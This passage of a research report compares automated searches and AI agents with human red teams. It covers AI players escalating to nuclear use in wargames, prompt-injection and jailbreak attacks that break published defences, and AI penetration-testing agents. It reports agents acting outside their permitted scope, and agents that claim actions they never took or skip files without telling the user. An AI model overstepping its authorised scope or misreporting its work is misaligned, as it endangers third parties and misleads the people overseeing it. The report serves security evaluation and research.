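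In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same US–China crisis to national-security experts and to language models. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the details of the scenario. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models also failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. This may be the most serious of the three findings for a red team, because a model that plays cautious and reckless commanders the same way can't show a planner whether a plan holds up against both.

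That experiment and a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues both used models that are now well out of date. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported that the five models in the Rivera study escalated in ways that were hard to predict. In 2026 Payne had newer, leading models command opposing nuclear powers in a series of simulated crises. Transcend's *AI Can Chart a Course to Disaster Faster Than Humans Can Notice* (2026) reports that they used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 games, and that no model surrendered or made a meaningful concession in 329 turns of play.

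A Red player that nearly always goes nuclear is of limited use for testing a war plan, because good plans and bad ones end in much the same way. But the behaviour may come from the game as much as from the model. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, with AI players on both sides:

| Version | Result |
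|---|---|
| Players set their own goals | No war, though there were nuclear demonstrations |
| Red also receives new tactical nuclear weapons | No war and no demonstrations |
| Red has an explicit goal: settle the dispute on its terms | Nuclear use |

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, too few, they warn, to show where escalation comes from. The runs still show that something about the set-up matters, because if the 95% rate in Payne's games had applied to theirs, three games in a row without nuclear use would happen about once in 8,000 attempts. Payne's games differed from theirs in at least two ways: the players had specified goals and chose their actions from a menu. The third version suggests that a goal can be enough to cause nuclear use even when players write their own moves. Neither study tested players who had a menu but no specified goal.

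Other researchers attribute the escalation to training data, which contain far more writing about deterrence and coercion than about backing down. Both explanations could be true. For somebody testing a war plan, League and Dawson's result is another warning that an automated opponent's behaviour depends on its objective. The power-grid program attacked different equipment when its objective changed from power lost to energy lost, and here one sentence of instructions was apparently enough to turn a crisis into a nuclear war. Real adversaries have goals too, so leaving the goal out does not make Red more realistic. The organisers have to decide which goal to give Red, and should try several.

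Two other studies isolate smaller influences. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) repeats each question with the answers in a random order and adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives a model nine fixed rounds of a worsening crisis, asks it to choose only the tenth move, and varies only the language of the prompt. This design is cleaner than a full game because the model's earlier choices cannot affect the result.

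All this research concerns how models behave. *MA-Bench* (2026) points out that researchers have paid much less attention to whether models plan competently, and it grades models' plans against yes-or-no criteria drawn from US joint doctrine. The most important question for replacing a red team is how many of the flaws that experts find in a plan would also be found by a model, and neither kind of study answers it. Researchers would have to give the experts and the model the same plan and compare the flaws they find.

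### Should these games inform real plans?

Matlin and Riedl (2026), in *Position*, argue that nobody should use a wargame with language models to inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. "Auditable" means that an outsider can check it. They name five ways in which such games can fail, which are easiest to understand through examples:

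- **Decision laundering.** A staff that has already chosen a plan presents the game as independent support for it.
- **Adjudication opacity.** Blue wins a battle and nobody can find out why the judge ruled that way.
- **Role collapse.** The model playing Red drifts out of character and starts to reason like a helpful adviser to both sides.
- **Escalation-through-adjudication.** Red orders a limited strike, the judge describes a catastrophe, and Blue responds to the catastrophe.
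- **Failure of strategic imagination.** Red never thinks of firing missiles from a merchant ship.

Wargames run entirely by people can also fail in at least the first two ways. In a 2001 exercise that preceded Millennium Challenge, control told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander had never known where they were. Joint Forces Command then told Congress that the exercise had supported its concepts, according to Zenko. Human wargames would therefore benefit from a safety case too, with at least a record of every ruling, the reason for it and every move that control refused. Outsiders waited years for such a record of Millennium Challenge. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that campaigns for declassification, reports that the Pentagon released part of Van Riper's account only after an eleven-year review.

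Matlin and Riedl think that, for now, open-ended wargames should be used to test AI agents that might influence real decisions, before anyone uses those agents to test a plan.

Many wargamers are less willing to wait, mostly because human games are so scarce. James Moorhouse, an Australian wargamer, argues in Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026) that a sponsor can usually afford only one or two games with one group of players, so it is hard to know whether the result reflects the plan or the players. With AI players, a team can run a scenario thousands of times under different starting conditions, then use a few human games to examine the branches that matter. League and Dawson also want repetition, because they found that most wargames that claim to be analytical have too few runs and controls to support statistical conclusions. For officer training, Garinet and Murphy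 argue in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education* (2026) that AI could supply varied and adaptive opponents where experienced human ones are too expensive, though they do not want it to replace instructors.

The US Air Force plans to use AI on both sides of its wargames. In November 2025 it asked companies for systems in which AI agents represent "every entity" and can play against one another or against people. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force department's studies and analysis, hopes AI "personas" of commanders could bring in the confusion of war, which current games handle poorly. He also wants a simulated adversary to think differently from the United States. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts this will work, because even a model that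 imitated human decisions well would not capture how strange individual people are.

Niewood's idea is worth testing, but evidence from Lamparth and colleagues suggests that a label such as "cautious" may change a model's play very little. A persona can also narrow the search. Control used one to forbid Van Riper from using nerve agent, although he believed that the same persona was clearly willing to use it.

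The argument from scale is convincing for chance and starting conditions but weaker for adjudication, because a judge who is wrong about how well ships can defend themselves will make the same mistake in every run. Repetition can help here too if the organisers vary the judge's rulings as well as the players, reversing one ruling at a time to see which reversals change who wins. If the result depends on whether a missile defence works, people with test data should settle that ruling before anyone debates rulings that don't affect the result.

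Moorhouse accepts that models produce rulings that sound right but are wrong, and *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026) lists work that he would still give to people. They would explain Red's moves to the players, defend rulings when a senior officer objects, and write down any Red move that the room dismisses with "that would never happen". He says such a move is often among the most useful results of the day. Kernan gave Van Riper a similar response in 2002, telling him, "The OPFOR would never have done what you did." With inexpensive simulated games, a control group could refuse such a move to keep the live troops on schedule, then run it a thousand times the following week.

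## People and software attacking the same AI safeguards and computer network

Wargames need an adjudicator because their rulings can't be checked in a real war, but an attacker can test an attack on an AI assistant or a computer network by trying it on the working system or an exact copy. People and software can also attack the same target under the same rules, so computer security offers the most direct comparisons between them. Such comparisons are still uncommon. Only about 12% of the papers covered by the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) compared the software with people.

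### A competition and a search against the same agents

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as sending an email. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, hoping the agent will obey them instead of its user. Developers defend against this with extra instructions, further training, or a second model that filters out suspicious text.

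Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round the model's own rules. Most of the defences' developers had reported a near-zero attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. Attacks adapted to each defence raised the rate above 90% for most of the defences.

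In part of the study, the researchers had people and a program attack the same agents in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace. In each scenario, the agent had a job to do for its user, and the attacker tried to make it do something else. The program was an evolutionary search like those used on the anchorage, except that a language model wrote the mutations. The language model received a selection of earlier attempts, the agent's responses, and a score from 1 to 10 from another model, the critic. Like the distance between aircraft in the ACAS X searches, this score showed which failed attempts had come close to working. The program could query the agent up to 800 times in each scenario.

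The people entered an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked. The competition and the search shared 29 scenarios.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken, of 29 |
|---|---|
| All participants, counted together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Evolutionary search | 69% |
| The other two participants who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

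### Why 100% against 69% overstates the gap

The 100% figure counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, though not everyone tried every scenario. A large group can score high this way even if each member has little skill. If 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

The search ran once on each scenario. Nasr and colleagues observed that its results varied a lot from run to run, and they thought several independent runs would help significantly. If the 69% success rate were the chance of success for every run in every scenario, three runs per scenario would break about 97% of them. But if the search could always break 20 of the scenarios and never the other nine, more runs would add nothing. Rerunning it on the nine it failed to break would show which case is closer to the truth.

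The gap between the search and individual participants is much smaller. The best participant broke about two more scenarios than the search, too small a difference to rank them. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others.

The collective result still matters to anyone deciding whether a defence works. An owner who relied on this search alone would have found no attack in nine cases where people broke the defence. More queries would probably not have changed that, because the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. The researchers suspect that running more searches in parallel would be a better use of the extra queries.

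They also looked quickly through the successful attacks and noticed no completely new strategy, only ones already in the literature or on the internet. They did not report a similar check of the human attacks. A search that recombines known ideas is still a far harder test than a fixed list of them. In a larger set of tests on one specially trained model with an added defence, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 1% of the time and the search 99%.

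### Judges that a search can fool

Another program in the prompt-injection study used reinforcement learning and scored highly against one defence in a way that revealed nothing about the defence's strength. Automatic judges are often language models or similar classifiers, so they can be fooled much as the target can. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the attacks by hand.

The competition's automatic check also made mistakes, but participants could appeal to human judges because they knew what they had been trying to do. If an automated search's check wrongly rejects a successful attempt, the search discards it and develops new attempts from others.

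Agents are especially hard to judge by what they write. *GreyZone* (2026) points out that a response can appear compliant even if the agent didn't do what the attacker wanted, and that it can omit real effects. An agent might report sending a file it never sent, or send one without mentioning it. A judge that inspects the outbox will catch both cases.

### When automation appeared to win

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) found what looks like the opposite in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They studied 1,674 users of Crucible, a website with 30 challenges in which people try to defeat the protections on language models. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, versus 47.6% for those who worked by hand. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which runs the site and offers automated attack tools.

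The researchers had to infer who was using automation. They labelled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 requests and manual if it had ten or fewer, then used a classifier and language models to sort less obvious cases. Somebody who made two attempts and left therefore counted as a manual failure. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones eight. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, eight attempts would produce at least one success about 8% of the time and 472 attempts about 99%, so a program could succeed more often than a person without having better ideas.

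Persistence is an advantage, and an owner should expect attackers to use it. But Crucible's figures don't show how a program compares with an expert who keeps trying.

The users also chose their own methods. Only 5.2% used automation, and people who can write an attack program are probably more skilled and more committed than the average visitor. Mulla and colleagues point out a bias in the other direction, since people have little reason to automate a challenge they can solve in five minutes. Comparing users on the same challenge removes this second bias, and automation still had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30. But many of those challenges had only a few automated users, and the automated and manual users were still different people.

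More than half of the "automated" cases also included manual sessions, but these don't explain automation's advantage. The hybrid cases had a success rate of 63.1%, compared with 76.9% for purely automated ones, so leaving them out would widen the gap. Even in the purely automated cases, a person still had to choose or write the program, so Crucible mostly compares people with tools to people without them.

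The data therefore don't rule out the opposite conclusion, that skilled people with the same time and number of tries would beat the programs, but they don't support it either. The two studies barely conflict, because one compares a standard search with the best of several hundred people and the other compares persistent tool users with everyone who visited a website.

### What a fair comparison needs

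*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, *conceptual coherence*, is that the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing. In the paper's example, a medical study fails this condition by comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, and a larger sample would not fix the problem. The second, *measurement validity*, is that the test must accurately measure what it is meant to measure. A biased judge can violate this condition even when both attackers face the same target.

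To meet these conditions, researchers have to specify what counts as success, which attack goals matter, what the attackers know, what resources they have, and how to combine repeated tries. The last choice alone can greatly change a result. In one challenge in the prompt-injection competition, 0.4% of submissions succeeded against a defended model, but the collective success rate was 100% because somebody eventually broke it, as happened with every challenge.

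In another challenge, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against a model, and 23.8% succeeded against the same model with an added filter. The difference more likely arose because the two versions attracted different people, or because participants had more practice on one of them, than because the filter made the model easier to attack.

A fairer version of the 29-scenario comparison would give people and software the same time or money and the same feedback, and use the same judge for both. It would report how often a typical person and a typical software run succeed, and how many scenarios a group of people and an equally large group of runs break. Identical instructions might still be unfair. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that people can use judgement to turn context into an attack strategy, while agents need detailed descriptions of attack methods.

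### Network attacks in late 2026

Penetration testers try to break into a computer network with its owner's permission. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports a controlled comparison of penetration testing with and without a language-model assistant. The researchers matched 40 participants into pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly chose one person in each pair to have the assistant. Everybody had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network. The researchers also had the assistant attack the network once on its own.

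| | People alone | People with the assistant | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 20 | 1 run |
| Average valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 | 76 |
| Attackers with a finding on the internal network | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Actions outside the permitted scope, in total | 8 | 505 | 73 |

Software alone did much better than the average unaided person, but all of its findings were on the outer part of the network. An owner who looked only at the total would miss this limitation. The highest score came from a person working without the assistant.

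People with the assistant made 58 findings that the unaided group missed. The unaided group made 16 that the assisted group missed, including ten of high severity and one critical. Eight of the study's 128 distinct findings came only from the software working alone. Yu and colleagues also found that people with the same assistant tended to follow similar attack paths, so a company that gives all its testers one assistant may get more findings from each tester but less variety overall.

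Fifteen of the 20 assisted participants tested machines without permission, compared with two of the 20 unaided participants. This does no harm on a copy of a network, but on a live one it could disrupt someone else's business.

The study's greatest weakness is that it ran the software only once. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) found that one older model fully broke into the same target in 56% of its runs, so a single run would have been poor evidence of what that model could do. Yu and colleagues also used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, partly because it rarely interrupted authorised work with safety refusals, although stronger models exist. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult practice network built by the UK's AI Security Institute.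 The agent's failure to get inside is therefore weak evidence about what the best current software can do.

*AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a review of 111 studies found agents lose track of passwords, sessions and routes between the stages of an attack. An attacker needs all three to get from an outer machine to an inner one.

Two testing companies, NetSPI and Synack, compared 22 agent configurations with 425 assessments by people in their training programme. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI pentesting agents still lag behind human experts*, reports that the best model, with the best-suited supporting software, found 44% of the known flaws in the test applications, against 49% for entry-level testers. On one application, experts and agents each found 23 of 26 known types of flaw, and all 26 together. On another, an agent reading the source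 code produced 87 reports for 32 known flaws, leaving at least 55 for people to check.

Both companies sell penetration testing, so a result in favour of experts working with AI suits their business. They also score reports against a list of known flaws, so a report that matches nothing on the list could be a false alarm or a real flaw missing from it. A competition run by the training company Hack The Box had a similar outcome. Pogorelec (2026) reported in August, in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, that teams using AI worked faster but the best human team solved more challenges.

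### ARTEMIS on a live university network

These recent tests used copies or practice systems, but Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, used a real university network with about 8,000 machines. They hired ten professionals and ran several existing agents alongside their own, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other models, and another component checks reports before submission. The researchers counted ten hours of ARTEMIS's work, to match the time they had asked of the professionals.

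| Attacker | Place, of 15 | Reports | Valid reports | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top professional | 1 | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 2 | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 7 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | $18 |
| Codex, an existing agent, with GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | not reported |
| Lowest-placed professional | 13 | 3 | 3 | 25.4 | about $60 |

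The score adds the severity of each flaw to the technical difficulty of finding and exploiting it. The better version of ARTEMIS came second, and this rank does not depend much on the formula, since it would have come second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone or on the number of valid reports. The top professional had a head start, having studied the network from outside before receiving the official equipment.

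The paper's abstract gives a cost of $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional, but that was for the version that came seventh. The version that came second cost about as much as a professional. Neither version's cost includes the researcher who watched the agents throughout, ready to stop them.

ARTEMIS made more false reports than most of the professionals. In one case it reported logging in with a default password, when the site had sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have seen immediately that the login had failed.

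ARTEMIS's most serious omission had a similar cause. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a graphical remote-access page. ARTEMIS, which worked through text commands, reported minor faults in the same page and moved on. But text commands also let it exploit a flaw that every professional missed, on an old server with encryption so outdated that modern browsers could not open its page. The professionals gave up at that point, while ARTEMIS connected without a browser.

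Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each at least once. This suggests that the agent could carry out the attacks but had not recognised where to try them. Better models may well recognise this without hints, and those in this study, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now several generations old.

The test had limits that better models would not remove. The rules prohibited phishing and other attempts to deceive staff, so neither people nor software could find out whether staff would give out a password over the phone. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The test was also shorter than most professional tests, which last one to two weeks and give people more time to follow up on what they notice.

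### Why red teamers distrusted the tools

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed people in China who test generative AI for harmful output. Of 15 red teamers, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. They said the tools were inaccurate, performed poorly, or did not suit their work. One explained that harmful content is often too subtle for a program to judge, so a person has to review it anyway. Another used ChatGPT to turn a small stock of good test material into many variations, and the whole team adopted the method.

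More than half of the interviewees had been red teaming for less than a year, and the tools have improved since. In the survey of penetration testers that accompanied Yu and colleagues' experiment, 95% of 167 respondents had used language-model tools in the previous year. About three-quarters of those users checked the output substantially before acting on it. Even if software could do all the technical work, 85% of respondents would keep people involved, most often to control risk and stop the software from acting outside its permitted scope. The overreach in the experiment suggests that this worry is justified, but it also shows that having a person present is not enough to prevent the problem.

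The testing vendor Cobalt found that the share of organisations relying solely on AI automation for testing fell by 20 percentage points (Muncaster, 2026, *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%*). More than three-quarters of security professionals said that their AI scanning tools had missed critical flaws (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools*). A vendor's survey is weak evidence of how often the tools fail, but it shows why customers still want a person to check.

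The comparisons also cover only part of what a red team can do. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that AI red teaming has narrowed to finding flaws in finished models. They want red teams to start earlier, by asking whether a problem needs AI and how the system might harm people even if it works. None of the competitions or network tests let the human attackers raise such questions.

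Employers can restrict their red teams even further. Ren and colleagues interviewed one person who tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords. Software could work through that list much faster, but it wouldn't cover anything more. Another interviewee's team broke into a weather-prediction system and showed that they could pause the sensors. Managers wanted the defenders to win, so they ordered the team to stop.

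## Estimating the flaws that a search has missed

Lin and colleagues could see what ARTEMIS had missed on the university network because ten professionals had attacked the same machines. Most owners of a plan have only the program's report. If the report lists no successful attacks, how much that should reassure them depends on how the program searched.

### What a null result proves

| Kind of search | What finding nothing proves | Example |
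|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | No permitted sequence of moves breaks the stated property in the model | Lowe's repaired login protocol |
| Optimization with an upper bound | No permitted attack does more damage than the bound | Attacks on power lines |
| Random sampling | Failures are probably rarer than a known rate, under the conditions sampled | Random aircraft encounters |
| Heuristic search | This program found nothing with this budget | Evolutionary search of the anchorage |

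An exhaustive search gives the strongest guarantee, but only about the model it searches. Böhme (2018) recalls in *STADS* that a hacker stole $31 million from Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in July 2017. Researchers had formally verified the protocol involved, but the hacker exploited a flaw in the software that implemented it.

Null results from heuristic searches are the hardest to interpret. Tree search outperformed random sampling on ACAS X, so an owner should be more reassured when tree search finds no failures. But unlike random sampling, tree search has no formula for how rare the remaining failures must be.

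### The rule of three

If a plan fails in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a group of more than 30 patients.

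After 3,000 independent runs without a failure, an owner can be 95% confident that the failure rate under the sampled conditions is below about 0.001. Runs that share conditions provide less evidence. If the 3,000 runs reuse the same 30 weather patterns and the weather determines the outcome, they provide only about as much evidence as 30 independent runs, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 0.1.

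The limit is also a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can choose the conditions. A random guess opens a lock with 10,000 possible combinations one time in 10,000, so 3,000 random guesses will all fail about 74% of the time. The owner could then correctly report a failure rate below 0.001, but a burglar who has seen the combination can open the lock every time.

The figure of 0.001 is an upper limit, not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and that it is better to combine the zero count with whatever else is known. Even someone who initially treated every failure rate as equally likely should expect a rate of about 1 in 3,002 after these runs, a third of the limit. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits compounds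 the pessimism. An owner who combined limits this way for a plan with many parts might spend money on the wrong part.

### Failures that appear only once

When random runs produce failures, those failures can also help estimate the chance of finding a new kind. Suppose 10,000 random runs of a patrol plan produce several kinds of failure, four of which appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next run will produce a new kind of failure is 4/10,000, or 0.0004.

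The reason is that a run picked at random from the 10,000 has a 4 in 10,000 chance of having shown a kind of failure that appears in none of the others. The next run will be in almost the same position relative to the runs before it, so it has about the same chance of showing a new kind of failure.

The estimate is a chance per run, so the owner can't tell from it how many kinds of flaw remain. An estimate of 0.0004 could mean one missing kind with that probability, or 400 missing kinds with a probability of one in a million each. The estimate is also imprecise when the count is as small as four. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a general guarantee that, after 10,000 runs, the true chance is within about 0.05 of the estimate with 95% confidence. The error is usually much smaller, but the guarantee alone would allow a chance of 5%.

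The estimate also depends on how the analyst defines a kind of flaw. The warehouse intruder could break in at door A by arriving at any of nine different minutes. If the analyst counted each minute as a separate kind, many kinds might appear only once, which would suggest that the search had a lot left to find. Grouping them all as "door A during the break" would suggest, from the same runs, that it had little left to find.

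Böhme applied the estimate to fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and checks for crashes. He ran the fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library. Here a "kind" is a path an input takes through the code, and an input that crashes the program counts as a new kind.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
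| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 0.000007 | 0.0000008 |
| Expected wait for a new path | About 1.5 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |

Since a first crash would count as a new path, the chance that the next input reveals a crash is at most the chance that it reveals a new path. A tester who has found no crashes can report this upper limit and use it to decide when to stop.

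A related formula estimates the total number of paths that the fuzzer could ever find. It adds *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number already found, where *f*₁ is the number of paths seen once and *f*₂ the number seen twice. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, including 447 seen once and 70 seen twice, which gives an estimated total of about 6,370. After a week, it had found 5,392 and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408, so the early estimate was probably almost a thousand too high.

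Böhme notes that all these claims hold only for inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies the same limit to attackers. The estimate covers only attackers with no more resources and no better fuzzer than the tester, so an owner who expects a more capable attacker can't rely on it.

### Searches that learn as they go

The rule of three and the Good-Turing estimate both assume that the chance of each failure stays the same from run to run. Evolutionary and tree searches break this assumption by design, because they use earlier results to choose later attempts. AFL does too, since it keeps inputs that reach new code and alters them further. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo test, AFL had executed 70.5% of the library's statements. A standard projection predicted 71.7% after another five minutes, but the real figure was 83.3% because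 AFL had found a productive input and built on it.

In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for random fuzzing substantially understate the remaining risk when the fuzzer learns, a problem they call *adaptive bias*. A tester who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might have needed to run the search orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to fall that low.

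Corrections exist, but they are not yet accurate. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, first dealt with a different problem, which arises even in random fuzzing when one run reveals many new things. In their example, the hundredth run enters an unexplored part of a program and raises the number of code elements seen only once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing that number by the 100 runs gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such element. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03. On real programs, this change cut the typical error to about a fifth of its previous size.

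They then tested three estimators on eight programs with a fuzzer that learns. The "reset" estimator was at least a hundred times too low on every program. The other two, which make a separate estimate for each input the fuzzer has saved, were too high, typically by factors of about 70 and 33. Overestimating is safer, though it could lead an owner to keep paying for a search that has little left to find.

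*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, February 2026) is a plan to test a simpler remedy, published before there were results. The tester would wait to make the estimate until the number of code elements seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. According to earlier researchers, learning no longer distorts the estimate much by then. The planned tests include artificial programs whose true totals are known.

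An owner can also avoid the problem by repeating the whole search with fresh random numbers and counting each complete search as one run. Suppose that in six searches of a patrol plan, three flaws appear in only one search each. The Good-Turing formula then predicts that a seventh search would find 3/6, or 0.5, new flaws on average. Six is a small sample, and six searches take six times as much computing as one, but the searches are independent of one another even if each uses its earlier results to choose what to try next. The evolutionary search in the 29-scenario comparison ran only once per scenario, so its results can't support even this rough estimate.

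### Planting flaws

All these estimates describe what more of the same searching would find. To learn what a search is bad at finding, testers can plant flaws and count how many it finds. If a search finds 15 real flaws and 10 of 20 planted ones, it seems to find about half, so the plan may have about 30 real flaws. This works only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones.

Planted flaws can also show why a search failed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, published in 2026, describes an AI agent that audited an application with four planted defects. The agent never opened 25 of the application's 100 files and did not tell the user. Making it open every file would not be enough to fix the search, because it read all four files with planted defects from start to finish and still reported only two of the defects.

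Past flaws make more realistic tests than invented ones. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI models the same 265 code changes, which had introduced security flaws into Firefox, OpenSSL and other major software, without any hint of what was wrong. The best model found 78.1% of the flaws and the worst found 32.5%. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in the right file but gave the wrong explanation, so a judge who checked only the location would have counted these flaws as found.

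All eight models missed the same 23 flaws. If their misses had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Yang and colleagues cannot tell whether the cause was difficulty, strict scoring, a mistaken judge or similar training data. But a more elaborate system built on one of the eight models found six of the 22 it finished checking, so at least those six could be found.

Running several similar programs therefore gives less reassurance than it seems to. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a related warning about a project in which the same family of models wrote and audited a set of specifications. The ninth audit found nothing, which showed only that the specifications were consistent as judged by that family of models.

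### Comparing two lists

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching another batch. If a fifth of the marked fish turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about a fifth of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, also works on two lists of flaws. If the lists contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws and share *m* of them, the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

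Suppose a plan has 60 flaws, the model can represent 40 of them, and a search of the model finds 20. An independent human team then finds 12. The estimate of missed flaws depends on where the team was allowed to look.

| | Team free to look anywhere | Team confined to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws within the team's reach | 60 | 40 |
| Found by the search | 20 | 20 |
| Found by the team | 12 | 12 |
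| Found by both | 4 | 6 |
| Estimated total | 20 × 12 / 4 = 60 | 20 × 12 / 6 = 40 |
| Different flaws now known | 28 | 26 |

The free team finds a fifth of all the flaws, including a fifth of the 20 that the search found, so its estimate is right even though the search could never have found the 20 of the 60 flaws that lie outside the model. The confined team finds three-tenths of the 40 flaws in the model. Its estimate is right for the model but leaves out the 20 flaws outside it. The owner would have little reason to notice, because the total number of known flaws is almost the same in both cases, 28 with the free team and 26 with the confined team.

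The estimate is unstable when the overlap is small. If the free team had matched three of the search's flaws instead of four, the estimate would have been 80; with five matches, it would have been 48. For small counts, statisticians often use Chapman's version, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, which gives about 54 for the free team and 38 for the confined one.

The method also depends on the two lists being independent. If some flaws are obvious to everybody, the lists overlap more, and eight matches would lower the estimate to 30. The lists overlap less if the people deliberately look where the software cannot, and two matches would raise the estimate to 120. If a careless judge treats two different flaws at door A as the same flaw, the false match lowers the estimate.

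Researchers have tested capture-recapture most thoroughly on software inspections, in which several people read a document and list its faults. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, date its use there to 1992. Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 reviews of requirements or designs, the documents most like plans. But as *“Not Used Elsewhere” Is Not “Unused” in a Lean Formalization* (2026) points out, nobody knew the true number of defects in those documents, so the reviews could not show whether the estimates were right.

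Later tests mostly found the estimates too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attributed the low estimates to assumptions that software inspections do not fully meet, and proposed a correction based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Comparing one search with one human team gives only two lists of flaws, so the estimate is best treated as a probable minimum, unless the people looked mainly where the search could not.

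When the assumptions behind the estimate fail, nothing in the estimate shows it. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used three incomplete logs to estimate how many actions an AI agent had taken, and checked the results against the true number. With suitable logs, the 95% intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time. When the simulated losses fell a fifth more heavily on actions that one of the logs could not record, the intervals contained it only 19% of the time but were hardly any wider. Theodoro advises checking the assumptions by examining how the logs are made. For two lists of flaws, that means asking who made each list, what they could see and whether they talked to each other.

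### A fair test of substitution

To find out whether a search could replace a red team, researchers would need to measure what each of them misses on the same plan. A fair test could work like this:

1. **Plant the flaws first.** Outsiders put flaws into a copy of the plan before anyone builds the model. If they added a flaw only to the finished model, the test would skip the stage at which modellers leave things out. If they added it only to the real site after the modellers had finished, the search would have no chance of finding it.
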